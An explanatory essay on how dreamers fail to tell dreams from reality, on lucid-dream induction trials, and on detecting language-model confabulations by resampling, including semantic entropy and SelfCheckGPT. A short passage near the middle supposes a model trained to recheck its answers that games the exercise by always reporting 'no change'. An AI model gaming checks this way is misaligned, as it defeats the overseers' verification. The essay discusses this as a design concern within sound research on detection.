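Many researchers link this lack of judgement to the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that people use to plan, reason and assess their own thoughts. *Consciousness across Sleep and Wake* (2017) notes that one part of it, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, is less active in REM sleep. The sleep researcher Allan Hobson, quoted in *Pathologies of hyperfamiliarity in dreams, delusions and déjà vu* (2014), believed the events of a dream about New Orleans were real "despite gross internal inconsistencies". He argued that in some dreams the brain switches off its ability to test what is real. In lucid dreams, some frontal and parietal regions usually suppressed in REM sleep become partly active again, according to *Lucid Dreaming Frequency Associated With Grey–White Matter Networks* (2026).

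"Switches off" is probably too strong, because *Consciousness across Sleep and Wake* also reports that dreaming and waking thought are similar on many measures, including some kinds of self-reflection. It is also unclear whether better reasoning leads to insight or follows from it. Adams and Bourke argue that better reasoning can come first, because a dreamer who recognises an event as impossible must already be comparing it with waking life. But their evidence comes from people who already knew how the dream had ended when they described it. Blackmore cautions that the co-occurrence of critical thought and lucidity does not show that one causes the other.

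People who are awake also have to distinguish what they see from what they imagine. *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) explains why this is difficult, using the example of someone imagining whether a sofa will fit through a door. The imagined sofa has to behave like a real one, so the brain must draw on what it has learned from seeing and moving objects. Keeping a second copy of that knowledge for imagination would be wasteful, and copying only the image would not show what happens when the sofa moves. Brain recordings suggest that people instead reuse the system they see with. If so, the same system is active whether or not a sofa is there, and the brain needs some other way to tell the difference. A language model is in a comparable position because it processes its own earlier words and the user's words with the same network.

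Source monitoring is psychologists' term for working out where a memory or experience came from. In 1981 Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed that people distinguish memories of real events from memories of imagined ones by their sensory detail and by traces of the effort of imagining. Memories of real events tend to have more of the first and less of the second. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea consider similar cues for present experiences and find that neither is decisive, because people can imagine fine details and images sometimes come to mind without effort.

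Dreams can mislead a person because they are often vivid and usually unfold without the dreamer choosing what comes next. This may be why people can become lucid when they realise that they can control what happens, as they did in about 9% of the Lincoln reports.

### When an imagined pattern counts as real

Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, propose that the brain adds imagined and real signals together and treats the result as real if it is strong enough. If *V* is the strength of what a person imagines, *X* the strength of the signal from the eyes and *α* the weight given to that signal, the total is

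$$P = V + \alpha X$$

The person judges the pattern to be real if *P* is greater than a threshold *T*. Suppose *α* is 1 and *T* is 2.5. An imagined pattern of strength 2 is below the threshold, and so is a faint real pattern of strength 1. If the two patterns are the same, their strengths add up to 3, and the person reports that the pattern was really there. If they are different, their strengths do not combine in this way.

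Another theory predicts the opposite, that imagining a pattern makes a real one harder to recognise, because the brain discounts anything that matches what it is trying to imagine. This could explain the result of a 1910 experiment by Mary Cheves West Perky. She asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there, and nobody noticed the pictures.

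To compare the theories, Dijkstra and Fleming asked people online to imagine tilted stripes while watching flickering visual noise. On the tenth and last trial, faint real stripes gradually appeared, and the experimenters asked whether the stripes had been real or imagined. Each person had only one such trial, because anyone who knew that real stripes might appear would start looking for them. The analysis included 272 people. When the real stripes matched the imagined ones, 41% of people said they were real, compared with 25% when the real stripes tilted the other way. In the matching group, people who judged the stripes real also rated their mental image as more vivid, at an average of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 2.2 for those who thought they had imagined them. Both results fit the adding model and go against the idea that the brain discounts a match.

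Some people might have been rating the real stripes when asked about their mental image, so a second experiment with 339 people left the real stripes out. About 40 people reported them anyway. Their mental images on that trial were more vivid than those of people who answered correctly (2.8 compared with 2.3).

Foffani applies the threshold to sleep. Most memories and daydreams are too weak to cross it, but dreams do cross it, so they feel real wherever the signal came from. This explains why a dreamed sign looks real but not why the sleeper believes in it, because lucid dreams also feel real to people who know they are dreaming. Foffani therefore adds a further level of checking, at which a person asks whether they are awake or dreaming. The experiments behind the threshold model measured the threshold only in people who were awake and looking at faint stripes.

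Confidence does not reliably separate the imagined from the real either. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) asked 102 people, and then another 111, to look for faint stripes while imagining the same stripes, different stripes or nothing. Imagining the same stripes made people more likely to say that stripes were there. If they had allowed for this bias, they should have been less confident when saying yes, but their confidence showed no such drop. In the second experiment it rose slightly, from about 51 to 54 on the confidence scale. The standard statistical tests gave less clear results, and in the first experiment they found no significant change in either direction.

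At the end of the second experiment, participants correctly said that imagining the same stripes had made them more likely to report seeing some. Their average answer was 68 on a scale where 50 meant no effect. But those who thought the effect was larger had not been noticeably more affected, and participants' answers were not clearly related to their confidence during the task. Participants knew about the bias in general but did not allow for it when judging a particular pattern. Similarly, most people know when they are awake that dreams can feel real, but they rarely apply this knowledge while dreaming.

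## Whether practising reality tests makes people lucid

Strange events rarely make dreamers suspicious, so people who teach lucid dreaming have looked for a routine that does not depend on suspicion. In 1982 the German psychologist Paul Tholey introduced reality testing as a form of training. Several times a day, trainees seriously ask themselves whether they are awake or dreaming and check their surroundings for anything that doesn't fit. LaBerge also taught reality testing, alongside his own memory method. *Findings From the International Lucid Dream Induction Study* (Adventure-Heart, 2020) explains the theory that someone who tests often enough forms a habit, eventually tests in a dream, and becomes lucid.

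In *Lucid dream induction using three different cognitive methods*, Dyck, Schredl and Kühnel (2017) gave their volunteers the same reasoning. They told the volunteers to ask the question about ten times a day, especially at surprising or emotional moments, and to check whether gravity worked and clocks ran properly.

By a rough calculation, a person who asks whether they are dreaming ten times in 16 waking hours, and keeps up that rate through two hours of REM sleep, would ask about 1.25 times a night. If each test worked as often as the first re-reading did for the NightLight volunteers (83%), they would become lucid about once a night. Before any training, Adventure-Heart's volunteers had lucid dreams on about 5% of nights. Even if only one test in 20 carried over into dreams, that rate would double.

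### Early successes and later failures

*Induction of lucid dreams*, a 2012 review by Stumbrys, Erlacher and colleagues, covered 35 studies of ways to bring on lucid dreams. Six of them examined reality testing at home. The review names four that found an increase in lucid dreams and one, by LaBerge in 1988, that found no relation between practice and lucid dreams. Schredl, one of the reviewers, later counted five of the six as successes.

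The reviewers also scored each study's methods on a 28-point checklist. The six averaged 11.5, just inside the range for moderate quality, and none of the 35 studies reached the 21 points needed for a good rating. Many had few participants, and the reviewers thought the results varied too much to combine into one estimate.

Later studies were less encouraging. Aspy, Delfabbro and colleagues (2017), in *Reality Testing and the Mnemonic Induction of Lucid Dreams*, had 169 Australians record their dreams for a week and then practise for a week. Lucid dreams did not increase significantly among people who only did reality tests, or among those who also woke during the night and went back to sleep. Taitz (2011), in *Learning lucid dreaming and its effect on depression in undergraduates*, taught students reality testing. According to Adventure-Heart, two weeks of daily tests had no effect.

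Dyck and her colleagues also found no significant effect in a three-week study of 110 people, 30 of whom did reality tests. But they collected dreams on only four nights per person, including one before training began. During the training weeks, about 21% of the reality testers' dreams were clearly lucid, compared with 15% in the group that did nothing special. With so few nights, the study could have missed a useful improvement.

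The habit theory implies that people who do more reality tests should have more lucid dreams, so counting their tests is a more direct way to check it. Aspy and colleagues found no relation between the number of tests and lucid dreaming, and Adventure-Heart later found none either. Adventure-Heart suggests that the habit may need longer to form, since some of the early successes came after three or eight weeks.

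### Four weeks of asking

A longer study had already been run but not yet published. In *Testing the effectiveness of two lucid dream induction methods*, Schredl (2025) reports a four-week experiment that two students ran under his supervision in late 2005. They randomly assigned 81 people to one of two methods. Forty people did about eight reality tests a day, looking for bizarre events, sudden changes of scene and gaps in their memory. The other 41 used autosuggestion. Before falling asleep, they read a statement that they would have a lucid dream that night and repeated it silently eight times. Both groups reported practising about six days a week.

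Reality testing had no statistically significant advantage over autosuggestion once Schredl allowed for differences between the groups. Seventeen of the 40 reality testers (43%) had at least one lucid dream, compared with seven of the 41 people who used autosuggestion (17%). But the reality testers had also had more lucid dreams before the study, and allowing for this and other differences shrank their advantage to about a third of its original size.

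| Lucid dreams before the study | Reality testers who had one during it | Autosuggestion users who had one during it |
|---|---|---|
| At least one a month | 9 of 11 | 3 of 6 |
| Less than one a month | 6 of 17 | 2 of 13 |
| None | 2 of 12 | 2 of 22 |

The reality testers did somewhat better in every row, so the study does not rule out a small advantage. Schredl calculates that testing for one reliably would take 355 people in each group. More discouragingly, neither group had significantly more lucid dreams during the four weeks than its members remembered having in the previous four.

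Of the 34 people who had never had a lucid dream, only four had one during the study. One of the four dreamed of looking at the experiment's dream diary and thought that this was a lucid dream, which could now go into the questionnaire. The study itself seems to have prompted the thought, rather than anything impossible in the dream.

Schredl did not record how many tests people did each day, so some may have skipped them. He also asked people to describe only their lucid dreams, so the results cannot distinguish people who never asked the question in a dream from people who asked it and decided they were awake.

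### Remembering at the right moment

LaBerge's own method, the mnemonic induction of lucid dreams (MILD), trains people to remember an intention later, as someone might plan to post a letter when they pass a postbox. The sleeper wakes after about five hours and recalls a dream. They then repeat the phrase "next time I'm dreaming, I will remember I'm dreaming" while imagining being back in the dream, noticing something odd and realising that they are dreaming. They go back to sleep with this intention in mind.

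MILD differs from daytime testing in two ways that could matter. People practise it shortly before the dreams in which they will need it, and they rehearse concluding that they are dreaming, whereas daytime tests normally lead them to conclude that they are awake.

The early evidence for MILD was even weaker than that for reality tests. Nine field studies, all by LaBerge, Lynne Levitan and their colleagues, averaged 5.9 points out of 28 in the 2012 review. Independent studies have since supported the method. In the Australian study, people who combined MILD with reality tests and a period awake at night had lucid dreams on 17.4% of nights, up from 9.4% the week before.

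Adventure-Heart then tested whether the daytime reality tests contributed anything. In an online study, 206 people practised MILD for a week and had lucid dreams on an average of 16.5% of nights. Those who also did reality tests by day had them on 12.1% of nights, compared with 19.4% for those who didn't. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It also overstates any harm from the tests, because the group that didn't do them was already having lucid dreams on about 7% of nights before training, compared with about 3% for the other group. Still, there is no sign that the tests helped. Many participants complained that they were a burden and hard to remember, and Adventure-Heart now sees them mainly as a way for people who already suspect they are dreaming to confirm it.

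Some of MILD's apparent success may come from who stayed in the study. Of the 1,618 people who filled in the first questionnaire, only 355 finished, and people who weren't succeeding had more reason to stop. The study also had no group that went through the second week without a technique.

It is also unclear how much the intention matters. Another group in the online study woke at the same hour and moved their attention between what they could see, hear and feel, without repeating any phrase. They had lucid dreams on 16.9% of nights, almost exactly the same as with MILD. Waking up cannot fully explain this, because the Australians who woke at night but did only reality tests did not improve. Perhaps several kinds of mental exercise work if people do them between two periods of sleep.

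A small laboratory study suggests the same. In *Combining Wake-Up-Back-to-Bed with Cognitive Induction Techniques*, Erlacher, Furrer and colleagues (2022) woke students after about four and a half hours of sleep, had them practise for an hour and let them sleep again. Four of 15 reported a lucid dream after MILD, two of them with clear eye signals. Three of 15 reported one after reality testing, all with clear eye signals. Neither method was better on these numbers, so reality tests may do more at night than by day.

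Both results were lower than in an earlier experiment by the same group, in which people slept for six hours and then practised MILD for an hour. In that experiment, 53% reported a lucid dream and 27% signalled one. In a third version of the new study, the researchers woke 20 people at a fixed time in the morning instead of during REM sleep, and nobody reported a lucid dream. Few of them remembered any dream, so they may have forgotten some lucid ones.

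### Prompting the sleeper with a cue

Experimenters can also remind the dreamer by sending a signal into the dream. In one of Hearne's experiments, mild electric pulses to the wrist made six of 12 people lucid in a single night. LaBerge used flashing lights. Both men later developed devices for sale, and Stumbrys and colleagues warn that failed trials may have gone unpublished. Another researcher reported little success with Hearne's machine.

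In *Combining pre-sleep cognitive training and REM-sleep stimulation in a laboratory morning nap*, Carr, Konkoly and colleagues trained people for 20 minutes before a nap. The participants lay awake while beeps and red flashes came about once a minute. At each cue they turned their attention to their thoughts and body, and looked for any way the experience differed from normal waking life. The experimenters then repeated the cues in REM sleep. Fourteen of 28 people (50%) became lucid and signalled it with their eyes, including three who had never had a lucid dream before. Among people who had the same training but no cues during sleep, two of 12 (17%) did.

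Carr and colleagues report this difference as significant at the 5% level. That is true of a one-sided test, which considers only the possibility that cues help, but a two-sided test on the same numbers gives about 8%. The result is promising, but a larger study could find a much smaller effect. Other laboratories have had mixed results with similar methods:

- Erlacher and colleagues cite a study that combined reality testing with sounds during sleep, in which 14% of people had a lucid dream.
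- Wolk, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Lucid dreams from reactivating mindfulness during REM sleep*, played music that people had heard while counting their breaths, and two of five became lucid. There was no control group.
- *Inducing Lucid Dreaming Based on a Contemplative Practice of Compassion* (2026) describes an attempt to make people dream of a Buddhist deity. It produced one lucid dream in the laboratory, in a man who often had them anyway, and he did not signal.

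The dream reports that Carr and colleagues collected also show that noticing a cue does not always make a dreamer lucid. Almost everyone who became lucid had noticed a cue in the dream, but so had six of 13 people who did not become lucid. One woman dreamed that she was lying in the laboratory watching the lights. She knew about the experiment and recognised the cues, but assumed she was still awake. Another participant had a similar dream and realised she was dreaming because her hair was different from how it had been before she fell asleep.

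A third sleeper dreamed of eating dinner at home and made the agreed eye movements when they heard the beep. Asked by the experimenter whether they had known it was a dream, the sleeper said no, they had just felt they had to do it. This partly matches what the habit theory predicts. A response the sleeper had practised while awake turned up in a dream, but without the expected insight that they were dreaming.

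### Practising in scenes that change

Waking life gives people almost no chance to practise that insight. In *Virtual reality as a metacognitive training tool for lucid dreaming*, Signorelli, Tormen and colleagues (2026) argue that it is rarely dreamlike enough to make a reality test feel necessary, so people end up doing the tests mechanically. At the University of Trento, they built virtual scenes in which tests could give a dreamlike result.

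Thirty-eight people with little experience of lucid dreaming or virtual reality took part for five weeks. They all kept a dream diary and did about ten reality tests a day, prompted by hourly alarms. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. Thirteen people did only this basic training. Another 13 also came to the laboratory for eight sessions over four weeks. Each session began with about 15 minutes of meditation, in which they observed their sensations and thoughts without reacting, followed by 20 minutes in the virtual scenes. The remaining 12 did not meditate, and spent eight 20-minute sessions looking for hidden baseballs in similar scenes where nothing strange happened.

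In the training scenes, objects were out of place and details changed when the person's attention moved away. People learned to spot these signs, then to test reality by checking details, inspecting their hands or testing gravity. From the third session, the scene brightened when they did this correctly, to represent becoming lucid, and they had to keep spotting signs and testing to stay "lucid". Later sessions had stranger stories and let people practise flying or changing size.

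Each morning, participants said whether they had had a lucid dream, and they could answer "maybe". Signorelli and colleagues classed each "maybe" as a half-lucid dream and added these to the lucid dreams.

| | Dream training in virtual reality | Basic training only | Baseball search in virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| Dreams recalled | 218 | 367 | 288 |
| Fully lucid dreams | 7 | 4 | 1 |
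| Half-lucid dreams | 19 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 26 | 11 | 4 |
| People with at least one of either kind | 11 | 8 | 4 |

Lucid and half-lucid dreams made up four times as large a share of recalled dreams after dream training as after basic training alone, and more than eight times as large a share as in the baseball group. Both differences were statistically significant. But the dream-training group also recalled the fewest dreams, which raises its share. Per person, that group had about 2.4 times as many lucid or half-lucid dreams as the group with only basic training.

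Most of the 26 were half-lucid. In some of the "maybe" dreams people knew they were dreaming, but in others they only noticed something odd or wondered whether they were dreaming. People who had spent weeks learning to spot signs of a dream, and who knew what the training was for, may have been readier to answer "maybe". The researchers did not measure what participants expected, and nobody signalled from inside a dream. Counting only fully lucid dreams gives seven against four, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of 13.

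The number of people who benefited is also uncertain. Eleven of 13 had at least one lucid or half-lucid dream after dream training, which was significantly more than in the baseball group but not significantly more than the eight of 13 with basic training. Similarly, in an earlier trial by Jarrod Gott and others, twelve sessions of surreal virtual-reality games increased lucidity compared with no training, but not significantly compared with ordinary lucid-dream training.

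Only the dream-training group meditated, so the meditation may account for some or all of the difference. Elements of the virtual scenes appeared in only three of the 26 dreams, and in two of those they seem to have made the person lucid. If the training worked, it mostly didn't do so by giving people a familiar dream to recognise.

The trial also provides a little more evidence about reality tests alone. The basic-training group did them for five weeks, and about 1.1% of the dreams its members recalled were fully lucid. That is within the range Schredl cites for students with no training.

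The idea behind the virtual scenes is still a good explanation for the weak results of daytime practice. Someone who followed the instructions in Schredl's study would have done about 224 reality tests in four weeks, all while awake. They would have practised not only asking the question but also answering that they were awake. The woman who saw the red lights in her dream and assumed she was awake made the mistake that such practice never corrects. In the Trento scenes, by contrast, a test could reveal that something was wrong, and people had to notice it and act on it.

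A fairer trial would give everyone the same headset, meditation and instructions to test reality, and vary only whether anything in the scenes ever changed. Teaching a language model to recheck its answers raises the same concern. If it practised only on questions it answers the same way every time, it could get every exercise right by always reporting that nothing had changed.

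## Detecting confabulations by sampling the answer again

A model that had learned to always report "no change" would do worst on questions about obscure facts, because its answers to them vary most between samples. Researchers have used this variation to build detectors for confabulations. A program asks the model the same question several times, counts how many different meanings the answers have, and flags the question if they disagree.

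### Why invented details vary

A model rarely gets Einstein's birthday wrong, because the date appears many times in its training text. Other birthdays may appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. In Kalai and colleagues' mathematical analysis, each birthday is an independent random choice from the possible dates, so learning a million other birthdays does not help with the next one.

Pretraining also discourages a model from settling on a guess. For each piece of text, the penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what actually came next. Suppose a model has no information about a birthday. If it gives every date the same probability, the penalty is ln 365, or about 5.9, whatever the correct date is. If it puts 99% on one date and divides the rest equally, the penalty is almost zero when that date is right, but about 10.5 in the other 364 cases out of 365. Spreading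 the probability evenly gives a lower average penalty, so the trained model doesn't favor any single date.

If a model's answers were drawn evenly at random from 365 dates, three samples would all differ 99% of the time. DeepSeek-V3's three answers for Kalai's birthday did all differ. There are even more plausible dissertation titles than dates in a year. When Kalai and colleagues asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Kalai's dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong.

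Wrong answers repeat more often when there are few plausible alternatives. In an example from OATML, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D. If the two answers are equally likely, two samples will match half the time. Ten samples will all match only about once in 500 attempts, so it helps to draw more than two.

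Later training can reduce the variation between a model's answers without adding any knowledge. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched how often its answers were right, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) warns that answers from models trained to follow instructions may vary little in meaning even when the models are uncertain. Resampling will miss some confabulations in these models, which include nearly all the chatbots people use.

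### Semantic entropy step by step

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, turned the idea into a measurement, which OATML revised for a study in Nature the following year. It has four steps:

1. Draw several samples. The program asks the same question each time in a fresh context, at a temperature above 0. Both studies drew ten answers per question.
2. Group the samples by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well. The program judges them together with the question, because "Paris" on its own does not entail "The capital of France is Paris". A small model trained to recognise entailment can do the judging, or a general one such as GPT-3.5.
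3. Compute the entropy. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of samples in group *i*, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

4. Flag the question if *H* is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose ten samples fall into groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The four terms are 0.367, 0.361, 0.322 and 0.230, so *H* is 1.28. Groups of 9 and 1 give 0.095 + 0.230, or about 0.33. Raising *e* to the power *H* gives the number of equally likely meanings that would be just as varied, which is 3.6 for the first set of answers and 1.4 for the second.

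| Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy | Share of samples in the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | 90% |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.23 | 60% |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 | 40% |
| Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 | 10% |

This measure differs from earlier ones because it groups answers that mean the same thing. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 50%, "It's Paris" with 40% and "London" with 10%. If the program counts each wording separately, the entropy is 0.94, the same as if the second answer were "Rome". If it groups the two Paris answers, the entropy falls to 0.33.

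The size of the largest group is worth checking as well as *H*, because different groupings can have almost the same entropy. In the table, six matching answers plus four that each differ score about the same as groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the question is about a birthday, six matching dates are very unlikely to come from random guessing, so the model has probably learned some connection between the person and that date.

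The calculation above only counts samples. The main version of semantic entropy also weights each answer by the probability the model gave to its tokens, but many commercial services do not reveal these probabilities. OATML found that counting alone works about as well.

Ten samples also underestimate how varied the answers are. Their entropy can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30, although an even spread over 365 dates has an entropy of 5.9. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate what a small sample has missed. The share of samples whose meaning has come up only once is roughly the chance that the next sample will have a new meaning. For ten samples in groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1, that chance is about 10%. Kalai and colleagues use the same idea to link a model's error rate to the facts that appear once in its training text, and *SENECA* (2026) uses it to estimate entropy from few samples. *When Does Delegation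 Beat Majority?* (2026) uses an older correction, which adds the number of groups minus one, divided by twice the number of samples. For the same groups, this raises the entropy estimate from 1.28 to 1.43. Such corrections affect a detector's results only if they change which questions score highest.

Temperature also affects the result. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5, because lower settings gave too little variety and higher ones made the answers less accurate. OATML later used a temperature of 1 and did not find the method very sensitive to such choices. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) still advises adjusting the temperature, since too much variety inflates the entropy and too little hides real disagreement.

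### A better second look than a dreamer's

A dreamer who rereads a sign remembers the first wording, and that memory can shape the second, but a model in a fresh context is given only the question, without its first answer. OATML change only the random seed between samples. Any difference between two answers therefore comes from the spread of the model's probabilities, not from an attempt to match or improve on the first answer.

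A program can also repeat the question a hundred times, whereas a lucid dreamer may wake up after one or two re-readings. The model's samples are independent, so each one adds a known amount of information. It is doubtful that the NightLight volunteers' re-readings were independent. If a model gives a particular false answer 80% of the time, two samples will both give it 64% of the time, but ten samples will all give it only 11% of the time.

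More samples measure the model's probabilities more precisely, but they add no information from outside the model, so they still miss stable errors.

### How well it detects wrong answers

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on Meta's publicly released OPT models. On trivia questions, ten samples from the largest model they used contained an average of 3.9 different meanings when its answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79, and semantic entropy raised this to 0.83. On questions about a passage that the model could read, the averages were closer, at 1.8 and 1.3. Counting gave an AUROC of only 0.66 on these questions, while semantic entropy gave 0.77.

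For the Nature study, OATML tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions about trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and school arithmetic. The group used 400 test questions from each set. Some questions came with passages, which the group left out because the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes to study. Each model gave one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which GPT-4 marked against a reference answer. The model then gave ten more answers at temperature 1 for the entropy calculation.

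| Detector | What it uses | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten samples, grouped by meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's probability that its answer is true, after seeing the other samples | 0.698 |
| Plain entropy | The samples' token probabilities, with no grouping | 0.691 |
| Trained classifier | The model's internal state, with labelled right and wrong answers to learn from | 0.687 |

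Semantic entropy scored a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one 79% of the time. The average for each model family and size was between 78% and 81%. The trained classifier did even worse on kinds of questions it had not seen in training.

P(True) is the closest of these to a model checking itself. The model receives a list of its own sampled answers and judges whether its main answer is true, usually after up to 20 worked examples. Although the list showed where the answers disagreed, the model's verdict was less useful than a simple calculation on the same kind of samples. OATML conclude that models are better at telling what they don't know than earlier work had suggested, but "they just don't know they know what they don't know". P(True) did improve with model size, and the largest model studied had 70 billion parameters, so this gap may be smaller in today's models.

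The wrong answers in the study included stable errors, so 0.79 understates how well the method finds confabulations. But 0.79 is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to trust an answer, because a stable error is just as wrong as a confabulation.

### Checking a long answer claim by claim

Two accurate biographies of the same person can differ in every sentence, because one begins with the family and the other with the career. Comparing whole samples would make both look unreliable. OATML therefore had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage, and checked them in stages:

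1. A model split the biographies into 150 separate claims, 45 of which turned out to be false.
2. For each claim, it wrote six questions that the claim might answer.
3. GPT-4 answered each question three times, as briefly as possible.
4. The program computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim.
5. It averaged the entropy over the six questions to give the claim a score.

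If more than half the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the program gave the question the highest possible entropy. Using the scores to detect false claims worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, and better than a version of P(True). Most of the method's errors came from the second step, because some questions were not about the main point of the claim.

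In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) compare each sentence with whole new passages instead of using questions. They used GPT-3 to write 238 Wikipedia-style articles about people and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. Forty per cent were entirely wrong, 33% were partly wrong and 27% were accurate. They then used GPT-3 to write 20 more versions of each article. The most accurate variant of the method uses ChatGPT to check whether each new version supports a given sentence. Higher scores mean less support, so a sentence that only four of the 20 versions support scores 0.8 out of 1.

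The results use the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a detector finds most of the target sentences and picks few others. A detector that guesses randomly gets a score equal to the percentage of sentences that are targets.

| Detector | Finding false sentences | Finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 54.0 |
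| Twenty new versions, judged by a language model | 93.4 | 67.1 |
| The real Wikipedia introduction, judged by a language model | 93.6 | 73.1 |

Comparing a GPT-3 article with 20 other versions that GPT-3 generated was almost as useful for finding false sentences as comparing it with the real article. But GPT-3 had invented some articles from start to finish, which made the task easier. A reliable source was much more useful when an article mixed fact and invention. When Manakul and colleagues excluded the fully invented articles and looked only for entirely wrong sentences, checking against the other versions scored 53.2 and checking against the real introduction scored 65.3, compared with 29.7 for guessing.

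SelfCheckGPT scores a sentence, whereas semantic entropy scores a question. If ten samples split 9 to 1 between two answers, the entropy is 0.33 whichever answer the user received, though a user who received the less common one would want a much stronger warning. OATML largely avoid this problem in their tests by taking the main answer at a low temperature, where a model usually gives its most likely answer.

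### False alarms

Some false alarms come from how the program groups answers. OATML asked LLaMA 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and each sampled answer was either "1998" or "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. For the biographies, OATML used a looser rule that would have grouped these two answers together, because it requires only that at least one answer entails the other and neither contradicts the other.

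Grouping can also hide a real disagreement. In an example from OATML's post, the program treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about what encephalitis inflames. Such mistakes are fairly uncommon on short answers. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of their program's judgements by hand and found that 93% were right for trivia questions and 96% for questions about a passage.

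Questions with several right answers are a bigger problem. If a model is asked repeatedly for a good book about ancient Rome, it might name four good books in the proportions 4, 3, 2 and 1. The entropy would be 1.28, the same as if it had invented four birthdays in the same proportions. Pesaranghader and Li advise asking about one isolated fact at a time. That works for a company's profit in a particular quarter, but many requests, such as those for advice or a choice of words, have no single right answer.

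Even on factual questions, an AUROC of 0.79 allows many false alarms. Suppose the detector's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width. A threshold that flags 20% of the right answers will catch about 62% of the wrong ones. If a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, the detector will flag about 123 wrong answers and 160 right ones. More than half of its warnings will be false alarms, and it will miss about 77 errors.

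This would be a serious drawback if the system refused to answer every question it flagged. OATML also suggests using a flag to warn the user or to start a search for more information. A false alarm would then lead to an unnecessary warning or search, but the user would still get an answer.

### Cost and cheaper versions

OATML estimate that semantic entropy takes about ten times as much computing as a single answer, and say that about five samples are plenty. The rest of the computing goes into comparing the samples. Ten answers make 45 pairs, but the program needs to compare a new answer with only one member of each existing group. Yarin Gal, the senior author, told the University of Oxford that the extra computing is "a small price to pay" where reliability matters.

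Checking a long answer takes more computation. The 21 biographies required 2,700 new short answers, or about 130 per biography. An average article in the SelfCheckGPT experiment had eight sentences, so checking it took 20 new articles and about 160 judgements by ChatGPT.

Drawing fewer samples saves the most computation. When SelfCheckGPT ranked whole articles by accuracy, its correlation with human judgement was 0.78 with 20 samples and 0.76 with four. Replacing ChatGPT with a small entailment model also made little difference, lowering the score for finding false sentences from 93.4 to 92.5. A variant that needs even less computation looks for the word in each sentence that appears least often in the samples, and scores 85.6. *SelfCheck-Eval* extends this kind of word count by grouping words with very similar meanings.

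Small entailment models can group the answers with little computation. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on six Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models, semantic entropy took only 3% to 8% more computation than plain entropy, which also needs several samples but no grouping. Nearly all the computation went into generating the answers. The paper's own method, which groups tokens by meaning, took less than a hundredth as much computation as semantic entropy on every model. Other researchers train probes to predict semantic entropy from a single response, as The Decoder's *Researchers develop low cost method to detect AI hallucinations* describes.

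*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) describes two newer methods that still sample several answers but compare them differently. Kernel language entropy allows for degrees of similarity between answers, so a program doesn't have to decide whether "1998" and "1 October 1998" are the same or different. EigenScore represents each answer as a list of numbers and measures how spread out the lists are. According to the paper, methods that use multiple samples, typically five or ten, still get the best results on several benchmarks.

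### Results from 2026

Newer tests show that the 0.79 from the Nature study does not hold for every model and task. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) tested semantic entropy on the small model Llama-3.2-1B. On one set of questions, its AUROC was 0.77, well above the 0.62 for the probability of the answer's words. On another set it was only 0.54, barely better than guessing. The model appears to have answered only about 4% of that second set correctly, which left few right answers to compare with the wrong ones, and the 0.54 is uncertain by about 0.04 either way.

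*BEACON* (2026) reports scores of 0.595 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark and 0.579 for an imitation of SelfCheckGPT. A combination of 31 signals, including semantic entropy and whether answers stay the same when the question is reworded, scored 0.825 in its best run. The gain is large, but it may shrink elsewhere because the combination's developers ran the comparison on their own benchmark.

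*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tried to make such comparisons fairer by running 16 detectors under the same conditions. The tests used models from the Llama and Qwen families and 17 datasets, with tasks including trivia, summaries, computer code and the use of software tools. How well a detector worked depended on both the task and the model. Detectors with access to a model's internal state could score higher than those that used only its text, but did not do so reliably. It therefore makes sense to test a detector on one's own model and questions before relying on it.

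These studies mostly used small or medium-sized open models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a simple form of resampling on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, four of the strongest models of 2025. Each model answered the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test twice, independently. It then judged whether its two answers to each question were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. All four models made fewer errors this way but also gave fewer right answers.

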